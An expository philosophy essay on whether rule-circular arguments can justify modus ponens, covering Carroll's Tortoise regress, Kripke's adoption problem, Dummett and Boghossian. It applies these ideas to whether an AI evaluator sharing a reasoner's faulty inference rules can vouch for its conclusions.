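# Rule-circular justification of inference rules and its use in validating AI reasoners

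## Rules, premises and Lewis Carroll's regress

A rule of inference is a pattern by which a reasoner moves from some beliefs or statements to another. The best known is modus ponens, which takes one from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". For example, from "it is day" and "if it is day, it is light", one can infer "it is light". Logicians call a rule valid, or truth-preserving, if it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Hardly anyone doubts that modus ponens is valid, though *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil 2025) mentions that advocates of a system called the Logic of Paradox reject it. It is harder to say what justifies accepting the rule. Modus ponens is so basic that an argument for it will probably use it at some step. Such an argument is rule-circular, meaning that it relies on the rule it defends. It need not also be premise-circular,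 which would mean listing its own conclusion among its premises. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule-circular argument can justify anything.

The same question arises in practice when one AI system checks another's work. Suppose a language model writes out a chain of reasoning, and a second model, trained in much the same way, checks it for mistakes. If both models tend to make the same bad step, the second will fail to catch it. How much, if anything, does its approval then count for?

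### Using a rule and believing that it is valid

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, start from the difference between using a logical principle and believing that it is sound (in this context, valid). A student can learn from a textbook to believe, roughly, that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. Whether someone uses the rule shows in what they do on coming to accept "p" and "if p then q". A person can do either without the other. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) with a silly pupil who knows the logicians' formulas by heart but argues badly, and a sharp one who argues well but has never heard of formal logic.

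On a thin conception of using a rule, which Boghossian and Wright say satisfies many philosophers, a person needs only the right kind of disposition to act as the rule prescribes. On a richer conception, the person must also act that way because the rule guides them. On either conception, using a rule is something a person does or tends to do, and a person could have the belief about the rule without that tendency.

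### The dialogue of 1895

In 1895 the journal *Mind* published a three-page dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the mathematician and logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to the dialogue in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published the year before drew answers at once. Philosophers now treat the dialogue as a classic.

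Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes the two runners from Zeno's ancient paradox and lets them talk after the race. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write in his notebook two steps from the first proposition of Euclid, together with the conclusion that readers of Euclid draw from them:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
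- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. He also agrees that a reader might fail to reach Z, either by accepting that if A and B are true then Z must be true but not believing A and B, or by believing A and B but not accepting that conditional. The Tortoise then takes the role of the second kind of reader and challenges Achilles to use logic to force the Tortoise to accept Z.

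Achilles does the natural thing and asks the Tortoise to accept the missing conditional:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts it as soon as Achilles has written it down. But the premises are now A, B and C, and when Achilles says that Z follows from those, the Tortoise observes that he has just stated another conditional, which someone might fail to see:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

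The Tortoise grants D as well. Achilles says that they have reached the end, and that if the Tortoise still refuses to accept Z, Logic will force it to. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds a fifth premise to the notebook, (E), that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes the spot again some months later, Achilles has entered a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

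Adding premises doesn't help Achilles because each addition changes the inference he has to justify. C is the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Once C is on the list, though, Achilles has to infer Z from A, B and C, and C does not cover that step. D covers it, but adding D gives him four premises to infer from, and D covers only three. Adding C also changes the form of the argument. The original argument applies a general statement about equal things to one triangle. The new one infers "Z" from "A and B" and "if A and B then Z", which is modus ponens. So a Tortoise that accepts C but not Z is declining to use modus ponens, and Achilles keeps giving it premises that it could use only by applying that rule.

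The regress is easy to write in symbols, with "∧" for "and", "→" for "if … then", and C₁, C₂ and C₃ for Carroll's C, D and E:

- C₁ = (A ∧ B) → Z
- C₂ = (A ∧ B ∧ C₁) → Z
- C₃ = (A ∧ B ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂) → Z
- in general, Cₙ₊₁ = (A ∧ B ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → Z

From C₂ onwards, each of these conditionals is a truth of logic. Its left-hand side already contains both A ∧ B and (A ∧ B) → Z, so it holds whatever A, B and Z are, and the Tortoise commits itself to nothing new by granting it. Achilles would gain nothing by writing down the whole infinite series at once, because the Tortoise would believe more premises but would still have to infer Z from them.

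### Where Achilles goes wrong

Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, derives a version of Carroll's regress for reasoning in general from four assumptions. They are that (1) to reason from premises to a conclusion, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion; (2) reasoning is a process that begins with beliefs in the premises, passes through this "taking", and ends with an attitude to the conclusion; (3) the taking is a belief or something close to one; and (4) the taking serves as a further premise. Together, these assumptions imply that each inference has one more premise than it seemed to have, and that the enlarged set of premises requires a new taking, without end.

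She distinguishes this from a regress of justification, which begins when someone asks what justifies the taking. A philosopher could stop the regress of justification by holding that some beliefs about support need no argument. Carroll's regress would remain, because even a fully justified belief can be written in the notebook as another premise.

A familiar diagnosis is that the regress comes from assuming that the taking is a premise. Principles of inference "are not extra premisses", as Ryle put it. A person reasons from premises, and when Achilles writes the rule in his notebook, he makes it another premise and has no rule left to reason by. Pavese defends a version of this view with the example of a ball dispenser. The speed at which a ball comes out depends partly on the slope and material of the device, but nobody would count the slope as a second ball. On her account, a person who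 says "therefore" presupposes that the conclusion follows, and this presupposition belongs to the structure of the argument. Each time the Tortoise challenges it, Achilles restates it as a premise and then has to presuppose something new.

This explains why adding premises to the notebook achieves nothing, but it is less clear what accepting a rule amounts to, if it differs from accepting a statement. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, doubts that it does differ, asking how anyone could acknowledge that a licence to infer is in force without treating the inference as licensed. In Simchen's view, the Tortoise escapes only because the premise Achilles wrote down does not mention itself. Achilles should have written C′: if A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true. A Tortoise that accepts A, B and C′ but does not accept that Z follows from the three would both accept C′ and not accept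 it, which is impossible. Simchen admits that a self-referring conditional of the same form would prove that the moon is made of green cheese, a problem logicians know as Curry's paradox. A pair of premises that cite each other avoids this problem.

The repair is ingenious, but it finds fault only with what the Tortoise claims to accept. Simchen agrees that the Tortoise can still fail to conclude Z.

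In Ryle's version of the story, a dull but willing pupil understands the premises and the conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this alongside the premises and still does not see it, so the teacher supplies another conditional. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason," Ryle writes. On this reading, knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and people show that knowledge by doing it. Similarly, a weak chess player could memorise every maxim a strong player dictates and still play badly. This reading explains how people could make good arguments before Aristotle had written down any forms of argument.

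But not every mental transition is reasoning. Pavese mentions a depressive person in whom every happy thought sets off an unhappy one. This disposition is regular and could even be stated as a rule, yet it makes little sense to ask whether the person has good grounds for the transition. An account of inference as skilled activity has to distinguish inferring from transitions like this one. Ryle says that people show knowledge of logical principles by making valid inferences and avoiding fallacies, which assumes that the difference between the two is already settled.

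Other philosophers find the mistake earlier, in the idea that a reasoner must believe that the premises support the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, holds that one can infer a conclusion from premises without representing them as supporting it. If that is right, Achilles's mistake was to concede, near the beginning, that a reader who believes A and B but does not accept the conditional is under no logical necessity to accept Z. He could have replied that A and B were enough, and he would have had no further premise to write down.

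This answer makes inference look blind, since the reasoner needs no belief that the premises support the conclusion, and a blind step can be valid without being justified. Pavese borrows an example from Paul Boghossian. Someone learns that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem guarantees that this step never leads from truth to falsehood. But a person who has never heard of the theorem, and has no other reason to think that the conclusion follows, is not justified in drawing it. Anyone who drops the belief about support must therefore find something else that distinguishes a justified step from one that just happens to be valid. Boghossian proposes an entitlement, a right to use certain rules that does not depend on first having a justified belief in their validity.

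These readings are largely compatible, and any of them lets Achilles escape the regress, but none identifies the rules he may follow. The same escape is open to someone who regularly affirms the consequent, a fallacy that infers "p" from "q" and "if p then q": if it is day, it is light; it is light; so it is day. He need not use his rule as a premise. He performs an inference rather than merely holding an opinion about one, and he can do so without first believing that the step is good. The regress is good evidence that reasoning has to begin somewhere other than in beliefs about reasoning, but it is no evidence about which starting points are sound.

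### The adoption problem

Carroll's Tortoise refuses to infer, but in lectures in 1974 the philosopher Saul Kripke asked about someone who is willing to infer and unable to. He was arguing against W. V. Quine, who held that experience could give us reason to revise any statement, including the laws of logic, and against Hilary Putnam, who proposed giving up part of the classical logic of "and" and "or" because of quantum physics. Kripke thought they were confusing changing one's beliefs about logic with changing how one infers.

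Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, reported and developed the argument in a 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman 2024) defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, beginning to infer in accordance with it. She claims that nobody can adopt certain basic logical principles, since anyone who doesn't already infer by them has no way to adopt them, and anyone who does has no need to.

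The standard test case is universal instantiation, the rule that takes one from "all Fs are G" to "this F is G". Fairbank and Hlobil retell Kripke's example. A reasonable and cooperative person believes that all ravens are black, but has never made an inference of this form. You show him a closed box with a raven inside and ask whether the raven is black. He does not know. You tell him a new principle, that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes you. You ask again, and he still does not know. To bring the principle to bear on the raven he would have to reason like this:

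- All universal statements imply each of their instances.
- "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
- So "All ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

That is itself a step from "all" to a particular case, which he cannot make. Fairbank and Hlobil explain that, however he might behave, no argument using the rules he already has leads from his beliefs to "this raven is black." A pill or a blow to the head might change him, but then his acceptance of the principle would not be what made the change rational.

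Carroll's regress can start from a single inference about a single triangle, whereas Kripke's puzzle needs a gap between a general principle and its instances. In *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, Besson (2019) examines several rules to see how far this gap extends. Someone who wants to adopt modus ponens from a general statement of it must first see that "it is day; if it is day, it is light; so it is light" is an instance, and on Padró's construal that already requires universal instantiation. The same holds for the trivial rule that leads from "p and q" to "p". Besson concludes that, on this construal, a person who could adopt neither universal instantiation nor modus ponens could adopt no basic rule. But she disputes the construal because she does not think that ordinary deduction involves applying a general principle in this way.

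Boghossian and Wright also think that the original argument fails, because it assumes that a rule can guide a person only if the person infers, from a statement of the rule, what the rule calls for. If every inference needed guidance of that kind, every inference would need another before it, and nobody could complete one. Anyone who thinks that rules guide inference must therefore allow some guidance that is not inferential, which seems to be common in ordinary life. A tennis player who decides to come to the net behind his first serve and stay back on his second can follow that policy without deducing at each point what it requires. Perhaps a newly accepted rule of inference could guide a person just as directly.

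Boghossian and Wright reject that version and offer another. Harry, a character they borrow from Padró, has some grasp of "all". He can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he does not infer from "all" to instances. Any statement of universal instantiation that he hears will contain "all" or an equivalent. He has to understand the statement using his own notion of "all", which includes no move to instances, so he cannot learn that move from the statement. If hearing it somehow leads him to start making the inference, it has worked as a trigger and not as an instruction. Boghossian and Wright extend the point to every logical word whose rules cannot be stated without using that word or a counterpart of it. This seems to me the stronger argument because it does not depend on any theory of how rules guide people.

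None of this rules out learning by practice. In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) reply on Quine's behalf, and according to Fairbank and Hlobil's summary, they treat inference as a skill. The person with the raven cannot acquire it from a sentence, but a coach could tell him what to infer in case after case until he does it unaided. On this view, Kripke is right about statements, but his point doesn't matter much because people seldom acquire skills from statements. However, a coach could also use this method to teach an invalid inference, such as affirming the consequent.

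### Stored statements and built-in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, applied Carroll's dialogue to the design of minds in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He argues that the Tortoise lacks a process that adds Y to its pool of beliefs whenever X and "X → Y" are already there. He calls such a process a dynamic, meaning something that happens inside a physical system, as opposed to data that the system stores and manipulates. A rock has no such dynamic, and it will not reach Y however many conditionals are added. The title refers to his view that a mind must have a dynamic from the start, because no argument can produce one in a system that has none.

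He extends the point from belief to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". A machine that stores the statement that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle would do nothing unless it also had a process that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to its action system. Proving to the machine that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if the machine already had a process for replacing its own code with code it labels more fuzzle.

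A commenter under the post objected that the Tortoise could demand a second dynamic to run the first, and a third to run the second. The reply was that a dynamic does something rather than asserting something, so there is no statement for the Tortoise to question. Another comment qualified this by noting that a programmable system, such as a computer, can acquire new dynamics from the signals it receives. Text can become a working rule in such a system, but only because some process for reading and executing text is already running. Likewise, if a developer states modus ponens in a language model's instructions, what the model does with the statement depends on the operations it applies to it. Those operations may be good or bad, since a machine built to affirm the consequent would also have a working dynamic.

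An AI reasoner is a system that works from a question or premises to a conclusion, and whose reasoning someone wants to check. An AI evaluator is a system that checks this reasoning by accepting or rejecting the reasoner's steps or final answer. The evaluator must also make inferences to do this.

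## Circular premises, circular rules and the purpose of a justification

Someone who wants an argument for modus ponens could write a very short one. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, gives this example:

- Premise: Modus ponens is valid.
- Conclusion: Modus ponens is valid.

The argument is premise-circular because its conclusion is also one of its premises. It cannot give anyone a justification for the conclusion, since a person would need that justification already in order to have a justified premise. Dogramaci compares it with another argument:

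- Premise: Mom says that modus ponens is valid.
- Premise: If Mom says that modus ponens is valid, then it is valid.
- Conclusion: Modus ponens is valid.

Neither premise is the conclusion, so this argument isn't premise-circular. But the step to the conclusion is an instance of modus ponens, with Mom's statement as "p" and the validity of the rule as "q". An argument is rule-circular if it concludes that a rule is valid, or good in some similar way, and uses that rule in at least one step. The bare restatement is not rule-circular, because repeating a premise doesn't require modus ponens.

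Few people would accept Mom as an authority on logic, which is an objection to the premises. Dogramaci asks us to suppose that someone is justified in believing both premises, and to consider whether using modus ponens would still prevent her from gaining a justification for the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about this, though they widely accept that premise-circular arguments are useless.

Premise-circularity is harder to define in general than this example suggests. "It is Monday and it is raining, so it is raining" does not list its conclusion as a separate premise, but anyone who accepts the premise has already accepted the conclusion. A definition broad enough to cover such cases may cover every valid argument, a worry that goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. Fulmer (2024), in *Is Validity Circular?*, finds that the definitions of "valid argument" and "premise-circular argument"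 are difficult to distinguish. For arguments about modus ponens, the narrow definition is enough, since the question is only whether the validity of the rule appears among the premises.

### The truth-table argument

A more serious argument for modus ponens starts from the meaning of "if". Logicians usually give that meaning in a truth table, which lists whether "if A then B" is true for each combination of truth and falsehood in A and B:

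| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Gullberg and Lindström (2007), in *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference*, use the table to prove in seven lines that modus ponens preserves truth. Put into words, the proof runs as follows:

1. "A" is true and "if A then B" is true. (Assumption)
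2. "A" is true. (From 1)
3. "If A then B" is true. (From 1)
4. If "if A then B" is true, then if "A" is true, "B" is true. (From the truth table)
5. If "A" is true, "B" is true. (From 3 and 4, *by modus ponens*)
6. "B" is true. (From 2 and 5, *by modus ponens*)
7. If "A" is true and "if A then B" is true, then "B" is true. (From 1 to 6, dropping the assumption)

Line 4 comes from crossing out the one row in which "if A then B" is false. In the remaining rows, B is true wherever A is. Line 7 is the result, and because A and B could be any statements, it amounts to the claim that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. Dogramaci's main objection to arguments of this kind concerns that final generalisation. The argument is not premise-circular, because no premise states that modus ponens is valid, but it is rule-circular, because it uses modus ponens at lines 5 and 6.

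Justifying modus ponens by looking at the truth table still involves reasoning by elimination. A is true in the first two rows and "if A then B" is true in the first, third and fourth, so both are true only in the first row, where B is also true. One can then ask what justifies elimination. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, considers a system in which modus ponens is the only rule not derived from others. Any argument for modus ponens in that system must use either modus ponens or a rule whose own justification depends on it. A logician could instead make elimination the basic rule and derive modus ponens from it, but elimination would then face the same problem.

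### Persuading and explaining

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett discussed this problem in his 1973 essay *The Justification of Deduction* and again in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991). He reports that most philosophers think any justification of a logical law must be circular and therefore useless. Dummett thinks a circular justification need not be useless. He calls an argument's circularity "pragmatic" if the argument uses the rule it defends, and "gross" if it includes its conclusion among its premises.

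He starts by asking what is bad about gross circularity. You cannot fail to derive a conclusion from premises that include it, so doing so neither proves nor explains anything. Using a rule in an argument for that rule does not always guarantee success in this way. Whether it does any harm depends partly on what the argument is for.

Suppose first that the argument is what Dummett calls suasive, meaning that you offer it to change the mind of someone who doubts modus ponens. She will follow the argument through line 4 but reject line 5, which only someone who already accepts modus ponens would accept. You could defend line 5 with another argument, but that argument would also need modus ponens or some rule she has equal reason to doubt.

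A philosopher may have no doubts about modus ponens but still wonder what entitles us to reason by it. If you give her the argument, she will accept a step by modus ponens. She also accepts the conclusion already, and wants to know why it is true. Dummett points out that explanations often take the form of deductive arguments whose conclusions we already knew, and that our best reason for believing the premises may be that they would explain the conclusion. For example, sailors knew that the tide rises and falls long before Newton derived this from the gravity of the moon and the sun. But his derivation would have explained nothing if one of its premises had been that the tide rises and falls, so gross circularity spoils explanations as well as attempts to persuade.

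Gullberg and Lindström apply this to a whole practice of reasoning. They think that justifying the practice means stating its purpose and explaining why people who follow it will achieve that purpose. If the purpose is to avoid moving from true premises to a false conclusion, a proof that the rules preserve truth provides part of the justification. They add that people who begin by trying to justify their own logic may instead find philosophical reasons to adopt a different one.

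The distinction between persuading and explaining removes one reason for dismissing rule-circular arguments, but it does not show that any particular one is a good explanation. Some absurd rules can support themselves in much the same way.

### Three levels of justification

According to Prawitz's *To Explain Deduction* (2017), Dummett's essay distinguishes levels of justification of increasing philosophical depth. The shallowest is familiar from everyday argument, where you defend a questioned inference by breaking it into smaller steps that the other person accepts. For instance, to justify inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", you suppose A, derive B by modus ponens, note that this contradicts "not B", and reject the supposition. Anyone who accepts the smaller steps must accept the inference. But this method only derives some rules from others, so it can't justify the rules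 that the derivations start from.

At the next level, a logician specifies how the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts, and then proves that the rules preserve truth. The truth-table argument is an example. This kind of justification applies even to the most basic rules, but it is pragmatically circular.

The deepest level concerns how deduction can be both legitimate and useful, two requirements that seem to conflict. *The Justification of Deduction* (Pinto, 2001) quotes Dummett's statement of the difficulty. A deduction is legitimate only if recognising the premises as true already accomplishes whatever is needed to recognise the conclusion as true. It is useful only if a person can recognise the premises as true without yet having recognised the conclusion as true. Dummett complains that philosophers usually keep legitimacy and give up usefulness by holding that whoever knows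 the premises already knows the conclusion. Anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical theory would then know all its theorems, which he calls nonsense.

One of his favourite examples is eighteenth-century Königsberg, which had seven bridges. Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. You could check this by listing every possible route and finding that each one misses a bridge or repeats one. Euler instead noticed that a walker who enters a part of the city by one bridge must leave it by another, so every part except those where the walk starts and ends needs an even number of bridges, but all four parts of Königsberg had an odd number.

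According to Dummett, we are entitled to treat Euler's argument as establishing what the long list would establish because of what the statement means. Understanding the statement is, in the first place, knowing what would directly show that it is true. Euler's proof shows how someone who observed a walker crossing all seven bridges could rearrange those observations into an observation of the walker crossing some bridge twice. The pattern was already there to see, but people could understand the statement without having seen it.

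This is why Dummett thinks the deepest justification has to come from a theory of meaning, an account of what people know when they understand a language. If our rules of inference conform to meanings that our sentences already have, a theory of meaning could justify the rules by showing this. If the rules instead help to give the sentences their meanings, there is no earlier meaning for them to conform to, and they can't be justified this way. Nobody can decide between these possibilities without saying what meaning is.

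Dummett thinks that a list of rules for using a logical word does not guarantee that the word has a meaning. This is his reply to the objection that inference rules need no justification because people can give logical words whatever meaning they like by choosing the rules. He imagines an International Academy of Logic that decrees which logical laws are valid, and that everyone obeys. One day it restricts how people may reason from statements containing "or", as quantum logic does. Someone who speaks the new language then tells you that either deforestation will stop within ten years or humanity will die out before the end of the next century. You know which inferences the Academy allows, but you can't tell how alarmed to be, because you no longer know what the speaker is claiming.

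Pinto doubts that Dummett's own theory can meet both of his requirements. Dummett explains why deduction is legitimate by holding that a correct proof leaves the meanings of its words unchanged. But a fruitful proof often seems to give mathematicians new concepts, as Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, had emphasised. Dummett has to say that such a proof only improves their command of concepts they already had, and Pinto finds this an unsatisfying account of how anyone learns from a proof.

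### Soundness proofs and rival logics

A soundness proof for a system of logic shows that each of its rules preserves truth. The rules belong to one language, the object language, and the logician gives the proof in another, the metalanguage, which is usually English with some mathematics added. (What a formal theory can prove about itself is more limited.) To prove anything about "or", the logician must first specify what it means, and the natural way is to stipulate that "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true. This uses the metalanguage's "or" to define the object language's "or". A logician who reasons in a certain way with the English "or" can therefore show that the same way of reasoning is valid for the formal "or".

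Dummett quotes a 1974 example from the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz, the rule for inferring "something is not P" from "not everything is P". To find out whether this rule preserves truth, we ask whether every collection of objects in which not all are P contains an object that is not P. This repeats the original question, so anyone unsure of the rule will be equally unsure of the answer.

Dummett replies that some soundness proofs do better. Consider the claim that in any bar with people in it, there is someone such that, if anyone is drinking, that person is. Classical logic, the standard system, makes this a logical truth even though it sounds false, and one can prove it without assuming anything so odd. Either someone in the bar is drinking or nobody is. If someone is, that person fits the claim. If nobody is, anyone there fits it, because the "if" statement holds when its first part is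 false. But this proof repeats in English a derivation that the logician could have given in the formal system, so it shows only that one law follows from others. For the most elementary laws, such as modus ponens, Dummett admits that the charge of unavoidable circularity is highly plausible.

The argument about the bar began with "either someone is drinking or nobody is". This is an instance of the law of excluded middle, which states that "A or not A" is true whatever A may be. A classical logician can prove that the law is sound:

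1. Either A is true or A is not true.
2. If A is true, then "A or not A" is true, by the meaning of "or".
3. If A is not true, then "not A" is true, by the meaning of "not", and so "A or not A" is true.
4. Therefore "A or not A" is true.

Step 1 is an instance of excluded middle, so intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, reject the proof there. They hold that a mathematician can assert a statement only if he has a proof of it or a method that would produce one. To assert "A or not A" is therefore to claim to have a method that would either prove or refute A, and for many statements nobody has one. Intuitionists think we have no right to assert the law in these cases, but they don't believe it is ever false, so classical logicians cannot ask them for a counterexample.

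The intuitionist can give the meanings of "or" and "not" in the same words as the classical logician, reason about them by intuitionistic rules, and prove those rules sound. Her proof will not extend to excluded middle, because she cannot take step 1. Each of them ends up proving the logic they started with. Dummett says a justification of this kind can neither persuade nor explain, since its success was guaranteed from the start. By that standard the truth-table argument explains very little, because line 4 uses "if" to give the meaning of "if".

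Not all accounts of meaning have this defect. Dummett's example is a system of Beth trees, named after the Dutch logician Evert Beth, in which a tree represents the different ways in which someone's information could grow. Imagine a person who draws one ball a day from an urn that never runs out, and let A be "a red ball comes out". At any stage:

- A holds if a red ball has already come out.
- "Not A" holds if no possible continuation ever includes a red ball.
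- "A or not A" holds if every possible continuation sooner or later reaches a stage at which A holds or "not A" holds.

In one possible continuation, every ball is white. A never holds along it, but "not A" never holds either, because the next ball could always be red. So "A or not A" does not hold on the first day. A classical logician can use excluded middle freely when checking this result and will still find that it fails in the tree. Classical reasoning about Beth trees therefore does not automatically make classical laws valid. Dummett argues that when someone uses such reasoning to show that a law is valid, they have proved something, even if they relied on that law along the way.

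But the result matters only to someone who thinks Beth trees give the right meanings for "or" and "not", and classical logicians don't think so. Dummett says that in a real dispute the parties have to avoid even pragmatic circularity. Ideally, each side would offer an account of meaning that let it defend the disputed laws using only laws the other accepts. He does not expect this to convert anyone, because each side will reject the other's account. But they would at least understand each other and be arguing about meaning, where they have more in common. Dummett thought intuitionistic logic was the right logic for mathematics. Potter, in *Classical arithmetic is part of intuitionistic arithmetic*, is less confident and suggests that it is hard to find any standpoint from which to arbitrate.

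### What is there to explain?

Boghossian agrees with Dummett that no rule-circular argument will persuade a person who doubts modus ponens. He thinks a reason can justify the person who holds it even if it could not persuade a sceptic. But he does not see what it could mean to *explain* why a logical law is true. The only explanation he can think of is conventionalism, the view that logical laws are true because people have adopted certain conventions, and he thinks Quine refuted it.

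The refutation resembles Carroll's dialogue. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people could not adopt a separate convention for each. They would need general ones, such as "whenever two statements stand in the modus ponens relation to a third, they imply it". To conclude from this convention that "it is day" and "if it is day, it is light" imply "it is light", we have to reason that if these statements stand in the relation, the implication holds; they do stand in it; so the implication holds. That reasoning uses modus ponens, so the convention produces the implication only if modus ponens was valid before anyone adopted the convention.

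Boghossian's objection is a good one if the aim is to explain why modus ponens is valid. The best reply on Dummett's behalf is that his deepest level of justification has a different aim. Dummett says the philosopher's problem is partly about knowledge, because she wants to know how we can recognise a law as valid and also use it to learn things we did not know. Prawitz takes this up in *To Explain Deduction*. Deductions have what he calls epistemic force, meaning that they can give people grounds for asserting things and so extend their knowledge. They plainly do this, and we can ask for an explanation without supposing that logical truth comes from anywhere.

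Validity in the usual sense does not explain how an inference justifies its conclusion. Prawitz (2024), in *The Validity of Inference and Argument*, argues that if each step of a proof only had to preserve truth, no proof would need more than one step. A mathematician could write down the axioms and then the theorem. Boghossian's example of the leap to an instance of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the same point. Prawitz compares the kind of inference he is looking for to Aristotle's perfect syllogism, which needs nothing beyond its premises to make the conclusion evident.

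He proposes that a person who infers does more than claim that the premises support the conclusion. She also performs an operation on her grounds for the premises to try to get a ground for the conclusion. For example, she can combine a ground for A with a ground for B to get a ground for "A and B". A ground for "if A then B" can be taken to be a method that turns any ground for A into a ground for B. Someone who reasons by modus ponens applies this method to a ground for A and gets a ground for B. Someone who affirms the consequent has the same method and a ground for B, but there is no general way to run the method backwards to get a ground for A.

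This is a better explanation than the truth-table argument because it describes what a reasoner gains by making the inference. It is still pragmatically circular, because seeing that the method will work in a given case requires reasoning very close to modus ponens: the method turns any ground for A into a ground for B, this is a ground for A, so the method will produce a ground for B. Dummett considers this harmless, since the explanation is for people who already accept the rule. A more serious worry is that this way of understanding "if" is close to the intuitionist's, and no obvious operation would give a classical logician a ground for every instance of excluded middle. Prawitz admits that he has made several failed attempts to define valid inference. So Dummett seems right that a rule-circular argument can explain something, though neither he nor Prawitz has a finished explanation.

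### Reassuring someone who doubts the reasoner

A developer might try to reassure someone who doubts an AI reasoner's conclusions by pointing out that an evaluator has approved them. If she suspects that the reasoner follows good rules but sometimes makes mistakes in applying them, the approval may help even if the evaluator uses the same rules, because the evaluator might have caught a mistake. But she may instead doubt one of the rules, for example because she has noticed that the reasoner tends to infer that one thing causes another simply because the two go together. If the evaluator makes the same inference, its approval gives her no more reason to trust the rule than line 5 of the truth-table argument gives someone who doubts modus ponens. Adding a second evaluator that makes this inference won't help either. The developer, who trusts the rule, might still use the evaluator's report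 to understand how the reasoner reached its conclusion, but the report doesn't address the doubter's concern about the rule.

Dummett's advice for real disputes suggests a better check, which relies only on steps that the doubter accepts. If the reasoner has argued at length that a large number is not prime, the developer can show the doubter two smaller numbers that she can multiply together to get it. This will persuade her when a second system going through the same argument would not. When no such shortcut exists, the developer can try to break the reasoning into steps simple enough for her to judge herself. The doubter may also be right, and she can look for what Dummett calls a recognisably strong counterexample, in which the same rule leads from plainly true premises to a plainly false conclusion. If she finds one, the developer will have to give up the rule, even if many evaluators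 have approved of it.

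## Boghossian's defence and the problem of absurd rules

Dummett thought that a rule-circular argument could explain a rule to someone who already accepts it. In *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian tries to show that such an argument could also justify the belief that modus ponens is valid. He begins by considering what would follow if no rule-circular argument could justify that belief.

### What a ban on rule-circular arguments would rule out

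The philosopher Gilbert Harman had criticised Boghossian's earlier work using the common assumption that nobody can justify a rule of inference by reasoning with it. He concluded that we do not know the basic principles of logic a priori, that is, independently of experience. He took the worry from Quine, who offered an empirical account instead. In Quine's view, people are justified in accepting a logic, just as they are in accepting a physical theory, because it belongs to the simplest overall view that fits their observations.

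Boghossian replies that a ban on rule-circular arguments would defeat Quine's account too. Suppose scientists use a theory and a logic to derive a prediction, and observation contradicts it. They can change the theory, the logic or both, and on Quine's account they should pick the theory and logic that together predict best. But picking them takes reasoning, and the scientists might use modus ponens, reasoning that if a set of predictions has a certain feature, it is the best set, that this set has the feature, and that it is therefore the best. Boghossian allows that Quine's method might settle some disputes about logic, such as the one about "and" and "or" in quantum physics, because the comparison may not need the disputed law. But the method cannot justify modus ponens unless people may use a rule while justifying it.

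The ban therefore leaves modus ponens with no justification of either kind. To show how far the damage would spread, he adds a linking principle: we can be entitled to reason by a rule only if it is possible to justify the belief that the rule preserves truth. (He uses "entitlement" for the right to use a rule and "justification" for the standing of a belief about it.) A child who has never thought about validity can meet this condition, since the justification only has to be possible. The principle also leaves open which of the two comes first. With it in place, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

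1. Nobody can justify the belief that a rule is valid by an argument that uses the rule.
2. Any justification for believing that modus ponens is valid would use modus ponens, or a rule whose own justification depends on it.
3. So nobody can justify the belief that modus ponens is valid.
4. If nobody can justify that belief, nobody is entitled to reason by modus ponens. (From the linking principle)
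5. So nobody is entitled to reason by modus ponens.

The step from 3 and 4 to 5 uses modus ponens. Anyone who accepts 5 has to give up this argument for it, along with every other belief that rests on deduction.

A determined sceptic could reply that she borrowed our rules only to show that they fail by our own standards. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the argument's instability proves its conclusion false, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. Boghossian takes the instability as a sign that one of the premises is wrong, and he rejects premise 1.

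Boghossian could have rejected premise 2 by finding a justification that involves no inference. Some philosophers hold that we see that modus ponens is valid through a faculty of rational intuition. In *Knowledge of Logic* Boghossian objects that nobody has managed to describe this faculty or explain how it produces knowledge. Others hold that belief in modus ponens is reasonable by default and needs no support, but they must then explain which beliefs have this status. If a belief has it whenever a person's whole system of beliefs presupposes it, then someone whose system presupposed that the law of non-contradiction is false would be reasonable to deny that law. If seeming self-evident is enough, then belief in Euclid's parallel postulate also had this status, because the postulate seemed self-evident for a very long time.

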